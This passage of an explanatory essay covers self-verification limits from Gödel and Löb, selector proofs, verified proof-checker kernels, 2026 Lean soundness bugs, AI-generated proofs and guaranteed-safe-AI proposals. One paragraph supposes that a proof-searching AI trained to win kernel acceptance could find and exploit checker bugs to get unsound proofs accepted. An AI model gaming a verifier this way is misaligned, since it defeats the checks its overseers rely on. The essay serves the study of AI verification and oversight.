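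The reply doesn't solve the problem, because the more elaborate selector also works for inconsistent theories. Artemov extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that includes PA, and PA plus 0 = 1 is such a theory. Given the one-line derivation d, which consists of 0 = 1, the selector proves that this line is true because it is an axiom. It then proves that 0 = 1 isn't true and concludes that d doesn't contain 0 = 1. Every step follows the rules of that theory, and PA proves that the selector always succeeds.

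We rule out this theory because we judge its added axiom to be false. We accept PA's axioms as true, so the argument for PA convinces us. Artemov concedes that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

Artemov later points out that the standard approach also needs informal judgement, for instance to reject Rosser's formula as an expression of consistency. This is fair, but Con(T) is false whenever T is inconsistent, while the claim that a selector succeeds can be true even then. So checking the selector proof can't replace trust in the theory, although Artemov suggests that trust in a theory's consistency "reduces to verifying a single finite certificate".

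A theorem of Gadsby's shows how little the proof requires. If F(n) is a mechanically checkable claim, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then F(n) holds for every n". When F(n) is "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", PA only has to prove "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which it does trivially. A selector proof of the consistency of PA+1 would require PA to prove that PA+1 is consistent if PA is. PA+1 would then prove its own consistency, so there is no such selector proof. Gadsby doesn't take a position on which notion of consistency is right.

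The theorem also answers an early objection that any true Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, would count as provable in this sense. Calculation proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, but a selector proof exists only if PA can derive the sentence from Con(PA).

In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) constructs similar selectors for set theory and says that they don't challenge Gödel's theorem. The selectors provide a uniform method for producing proofs about individual derivations, whereas Con(T) is a single statement about all derivations. The dispute is thus about what counts as a consistency proof, and Artemov's result changes what is proved.

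### Selectors as a source of certificates

Artemov claims that these results remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The barrier that Löb's theorem creates for P remains, because selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

P can still use a selector as a source of certificates. Suppose T proves that s(n) always codes a proof that command n is safe. When command n arrives, P can run s, check the resulting proof and carry out the command, provided the proof isn't too long. P may be able to do this for every command even though T can't prove that all commands are safe.

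Goodstein sequences are a natural example. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2, and so on. Each step replaces the current base with the next larger number and then subtracts 1. Every sequence eventually reaches 0, but PA can't prove this general statement. The statement does have a selector proof, as Gadsby notes, so PA can prove it for any particular starting number. Suppose command n makes a machine run the sequence that starts at n and switch off when the sequence reaches 0. P can then obtain a certificate that the machine will eventually switch off without running the whole sequence, which takes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps even when n is 4.

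## Verified proof checkers and AI-written proofs

When P receives a certificate, it relies on its checker to reject anything that isn't a proof in T. Users of proof assistants such as HOL Light, Coq and Lean rely on a checker in the same way. They keep it small, compare it with independently written checkers and, in a few cases, prove it correct. The checker's reliability matters more now that language models produce proofs faster than people can read them.

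### Searching and checking

A proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking it. Any person or program can propose a proof, but the result counts as a theorem only if a small program called the kernel accepts every step.

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) describes a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml code. The kernel has ten rules of inference, and HOL Light adds three mathematical axioms, including an axiom of infinity. OCaml allows only the kernel to create objects of type "theorem", so every other part of the system must use the kernel to produce them. Other proof assistants write out the whole proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Lean combines the two approaches. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a small trusted kernel and proofs that users can export and check independently.

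If the kernel is correct, a mistake in the search wastes time but can't produce a false theorem. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so Duclaux and colleagues could let language models write most of their Lean code about program games.

Kernels do have bugs, though. Some early versions of HOL, the system HOL Light descends from, failed to rename variables during substitution. Take the true statement "for every y there is an x different from y". Since it holds for every y, we can replace y with any term. But if we replace y with x and don't rename the original x, we get "there is an x different from x", which is false. Harrison also mentions a theorem prover's announced solution to an open problem, which people later traced to a bug in the prover.

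### The theorem that a checker is sound

Let K be a checker for the theory T. The claim that K is sound is:

For every certificate c and every sentence A, if K accepts c as a proof of A, then A is true.

This follows from two simpler claims:

- If K accepts c as a proof of A, then T proves A.
- If T proves A, then A is true.

The first claim is that K's code follows T's rules when it compares strings of symbols. It does not concern whether T's theorems are true. PA can prove this claim about a correctly written checker for PA without conflicting with Gödel's theorem.

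The second claim is that T is sound, meaning that □A → A holds for every A. A consistent T can't prove this for every A. If it can prove that K accepts every correct proof, it can't prove that K is sound either, because it could then prove □A → A for every A.

T can prove that some weaker checkers are sound. An easy example is a checker that rejects everything, and a more useful one is a checker that accepts only proofs from one finite fragment of PA. Verifying a checker for all of T requires a stronger theory or an unproved assumption.

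### HOL Light in HOL Light

Harrison used HOL Light to verify its own kernel, which looks like exactly what Gödel's theorem forbids. He avoided the conflict by proving two slightly different results:

- HOL with an added axiom I proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret the types of HOL as sets and show that each inference rule preserves truth. A derivable formula is therefore true whenever its assumptions are. Since some formulas aren't true, some have no proof.

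The axiom of infinity matters because it affects how large these sets must be. HOL has a basic type of individuals, from which it builds types of functions, functions of functions and so on. Without the axiom, one individual is enough, every type is finite, and the whole hierarchy fits inside the natural numbers. With the axiom, the individuals form an infinite set, and the hierarchy contains its power set (the set of all its subsets), the power set of that, and so on. HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these. Axiom I supplies one by asserting that there is a size larger than that of the natural numbers which can't be reached by taking power sets of smaller sets. Ordinary set theory already proves that such a size exists.

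Harrison had a practical reason for proving the consistency of HOL without the axiom of infinity, even though the full system includes it. Almost all the known implementation bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom, so a consistency proof for the weaker system would have exposed them.

A bug in HOL Light could still have allowed a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would turn up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic in a different way. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) explains that Isabelle is a generic prover in which HOL's rules are axioms of a surrounding framework instead of hardwired code.

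The verification covers a model of the kernel, not the OCaml program itself. Harrison translated the program's functions into HOL by hand and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. The model also omits a flaw he knew about, which was that OCaml let programs change a string after creating it, making the protection of the "theorem" type imperfect.

### From a model of the kernel to machine code

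*HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the missing rules for definitions. They also produced an implementation in CakeML, a programming language designed for verification, and proved that it follows HOL's inference rules. Their soundness theorem has the premise that a suitable model of set theory exists, and Fallenstein and Kumar later derived this premise from the existence of a large cardinal. The soundness proof needs a premise of this kind because it is in HOL4, whose logic is essentially the same as HOL Light's.

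A correct kernel isn't enough if other code can create theorems without it. In an earlier progress report, Myreen, Owens and Kumar wrote that they still had to show that the programming language protects the kernel from the rest of the prover. Kumar (2016) describes another part of the solution, the verified CakeML compiler, together with a verified HOL kernel designed to run on it.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light that combines these parts. They proved that every theorem the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the whole prover, including the compiler. The remaining assumptions are that the set-theoretic premise is true, that HOL4 checked the proof correctly, and that the processor matches its formal description.

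### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Jared Davis designed Milawa, the subject of his 2009 dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover*, to improve its own proof checker. The first checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs long. A user can replace it with a checker that accepts larger steps, provided Milawa first proves this claim:

If the new checker accepts a proof of A, then A has a proof that the original checker would accept.

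The claim is about provability, not truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. Milawa can replace its checker repeatedly in this way without moving to weaker theories, which P had to do in the descending tower.

After a replacement, Milawa accepts A because it has proved that a small-step proof of A exists, without writing that proof out. This relies on the theory's Σ1-soundness and not just its consistency, as did the wider rule that let P act on a proof of □Safe(*a*).

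Milawa can't prove its own Σ1-soundness, but Davis and Myreen proved it in another prover, HOL4, by showing that Milawa's theorems are true, including those it accepts after replacing its checker. Their proof also covers the machine code that runs Milawa. They needed no special axiom because Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL4's.

### Coq and Lean

Coq (since renamed Rocq) and Lean treat statements as types. A proof of a statement is a term of the corresponding type, and the kernel checks the proof by checking the term's type. This often requires evaluating terms, for example to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same.

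MetaCoq is a verified type checker for Coq, written in Coq. Its main theorem is that if the checker accepts a term as having a certain type, then the term has that type under Coq's rules. This is the first of the two claims about K. The checker must also always finish, which depends on *normalisation*, the property that evaluating a well-typed term always ends. Normalisation implies that Coq is consistent, because evaluating a proof of a contradiction would end in a term built directly by a rule for constructing such proofs, and Coq has no such rule. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Coq therefore can't prove normalisation for its full theory if it is consistent, so MetaCoq assumes it.

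Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that MetaCoq also assumed the correctness of the guard checker, the part of Coq that decides which recursive definitions are allowed. The guard checker had caused soundness bugs, so assuming it is correct is more worrying in practice than assuming normalisation. MetaCoq lacked some of Coq's features, so it couldn't yet check Coq's standard library.

Carneiro took the opposite approach with Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean. He first made it complete enough for real use and left most of the verification for later. It can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official C++ kernel.

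Normalisation fails in Lean because some terms never finish evaluating. Lean4Lean therefore limits certain functions to 1,000 nested calls and reports an error if it reaches that limit. The limit makes the checker reject some correct proofs, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong one, and the limit is high enough for all of Mathlib.

The correctness proof for Lean4Lean was far from finished in 2024. Carneiro needed the result that a term has essentially only one type. He thought he had proved this in his 2019 thesis, but the proof contained an error in a technical lemma, so he now lists the result as a conjecture. The thesis also proved the consistency of Lean 3 in set theory with inaccessible cardinals. That proof doesn't depend on the faulty lemma, but it doesn't cover some features of Lean 4. Because of Gödel's theorem, Carneiro doesn't expect anyone to prove in Lean that Lean is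 sound without extra assumptions.

| Checker | Metatheory | Where incompleteness appears | Code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (2006) | HOL Light | an added axiom I, or no axiom of infinity | a model of the kernel, without definitions |
| Milawa | HOL4 | Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL4's | the prover, down to machine code |
| Candle | HOL4 | a premise that a model of set theory exists | the prover, down to machine code |
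| MetaCoq | Coq | an assumption of normalisation | a checker for most of Coq, without the guard checker |
| Lean4Lean (2024) | Lean | soundness needs assumptions beyond Lean | a full checker, with only part of the proof complete |

### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel within a week in July 2026. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore a proof of any statement.

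According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The other bug was more serious because it did affect comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding it. A post by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. On 25 July Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready an hour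 after he reported it. They describe the bug as a mistake in the code, not in Lean's theory.

The same incident tested the value of independent checkers. Nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust, didn't have this bug, but a week-old version had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof got past both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean4Lean did have the kernel bug, because Carneiro had translated the relevant part from the official kernel. He had considered this similarity an advantage, since a proof that Lean4Lean is correct would also be evidence that the official kernel's C++ code is correct, but the similarity also makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check.

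Harrison argues that a particular proof is unlikely to trigger a bug by accident. This argument is reasonable for proofs that people write in good faith, but much weaker for proofs from a program trained to produce whatever the kernel accepts. If exploiting a bug is the easiest way to get a hard statement accepted, a strong enough search may find the bug. It may also find a way to get past two checkers if it can test its proofs against both.

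P's designers should therefore keep the certificates on which P has acted. After fixing a kernel bug, they can recheck the old certificates with the repaired kernel and see which ones fail. They couldn't do this with only a record that a proof exists.

A checker can also go wrong outside its kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a tiny proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The cause was a bug in a low-level text-handling function, which the developers have since fixed. Lean lets users establish some claims by running compiled code instead of having the kernel evaluate them step by step. This is faster, but users must then also trust the compiler and its supporting code. Lean's list of the axioms a proof depends on shows whether the proof used this option.

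### Proofs written by AI systems

In 2025, much of the work on automated proof still concerned isolated theorems and parts of programs. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes Cobblestone, a tool for automating software verification. Cobblestone proved up to 58% of the theorems in an evaluation with outside help, such as a proof outline or relevant lemmas.

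In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that an OpenAI model produced the mathematical arguments and that people helped write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code does not use "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step.

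noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that OpenAI supplied a list of twelve main results, each with the name of its formal statement and the axioms it uses. Because the proofs are available in Lean, a reader can check whether the code proves what OpenAI claims by studying these twelve statements and their definitions instead of the 249-page manuscript. According to the same list, only AI agents had reviewed the results when OpenAI released them.

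On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a Retraction Watch report in which a company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification.

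Some errors appeared within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one contained a sign error that also affected the other two. It revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

A kernel would have caught some of these mistakes. An argument that depends on a wrong sign would fail to formalise, because the kernel rejects the step where the sign changes. But the kernel wouldn't catch a wrong hypothesis. If a theorem should hold for all fluids and its formal version covers only some, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the narrower theorem. Levine uses a similar example, in which an AI tool gives a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

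Formalising a proof seems to be getting easier. According to Mint, OpenAI claims that its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If such figures become typical, there will be little reason to release a proof without a certificate.

### The layers of a soundness claim

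Suppose a company claims that its equipment is safe because P, a verified AI system, produces sound proofs. Each part of this claim needs its own evidence.

| Layer | Evidence for it | What provability logic adds |
|---|---|---|
| T's axioms are true | mathematical argument, long use, comparison with other theories | T can't prove this about itself |
| T's rules lead only from truths to truths | a soundness proof in a metatheory | T can't prove all instances of reflection for its own proofs |
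| The kernel accepts only proofs in T | verified code, independent checkers, tests | nothing about a particular program |
| The compiler and hardware run the kernel correctly | a verified compiler, tests, runs on different machines | nothing |
| The formal statement expresses the intended claim | people who read the statement and its definitions, test cases | nothing |
| The formal model fits the equipment | measurements, experiments, monitoring during use | nothing |

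Provability logic is relevant to the first two layers mostly because it shows what can't serve as evidence for them. A consistent theory can't prove its own soundness, and a theory that obeys GL may still prove falsehoods.

GL doesn't help find bugs in the kernel's code either. Suppose □A means "the kernel accepts some certificate for A". If a bug lets the kernel accept a contradiction, and with it every other sentence, then □A is true for every A. The axioms of GL then hold trivially, just as "x = x" satisfies Löb's conditions because it is true of every sentence. Testing only whether the kernel's answers fit the laws of provability would therefore miss the bug.

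Strong evidence for one layer also doesn't make up for a fault in another. A machine-checked proof that the kernel follows T's rules doesn't help if one of T's axioms is false, and confidence in PA doesn't help if the compiler is faulty. For ordinary mathematics in PA or standard set theory, the axioms are probably what a designer needs to worry about least. Harrison noted in the slides for his 2006 talk that even the flakiest theorem provers are far more reliable than most proofs by hand, and that mistakes in specification and modelling are more likely than bugs in the prover.

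A case from April 2026 fits this view. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) is a forum thread about an article that describes two bugs in software with a Lean correctness proof. One bug let an attacker put the program out of service, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A commenter correctly pointed out that neither bug was in the part the proof covered. The proof wasn't at fault, but anyone who relied on the program would have been exposed to both bugs.

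For P, the fifth layer includes the definition of Safe(*a*). If the designers define it as "the controller never enters state X" and forget that state Y is also dangerous, P can cause an accident even if every proof is correct. Reading a short formal definition is much easier than reading P's proofs, so it is a good use of the designers' time, but they still have to know which states are dangerous.

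### Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human specifications, and that this is the only way to guarantee that AI is controlled. They expect AI itself to write the proofs. AI could also help extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

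*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and many co-authors, presents a general framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a high enough probability. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines directed by Dalrymple.

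These designs check actions the way a proof assistant checks proofs. A large AI system that nobody fully understands can propose a plan and a certificate, and a small program checks the certificate before the plan is carried out. As with P's certificates, the Löbian obstacle arises only if the system tries to install a successor whose certificates would not be checked.

The main objection is about the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern systems of symbols, and that nobody has models of things like human biology that are detailed and accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. The same problem arises on a small scale with P's equipment. The proof of Safe(*a*) might use the assumption that a motor stops within two seconds after it is switched off. If a worn brake makes it take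 three, the equipment is no longer safe, even though the certificate is still a correct proof.

Supporters reply that a world model can leave open whatever the modellers are unsure about, as long as the proof covers every remaining possibility. For the motor, the modellers could assume only that it stops within five seconds. The controller can also measure the stopping time and switch to a simple emergency routine if the motor takes longer than that.

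This is a good reply for motors and other systems that engineers already know how to model. But the more possibilities a model leaves open, the fewer actions have a safety proof, and the more cautious P becomes. The claim that five seconds is always enough also rests on tests of real brakes, not on a proof. The problem is harder for an AI system that gives people advice, because its designers would need a mathematical description of which advice does harm and a model of how people respond to it, and they could not test either one the way engineers test brakes.

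There may also be a shortage of attention. The 2025 newsletter warns that the money going into formal methods, especially Lean, doesn't improve AI security by default. Some of the companies want to sell software testing tools, and at least one wants only to solve mathematical problems. The next issue, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), says the newsletter will focus more directly on AI security.
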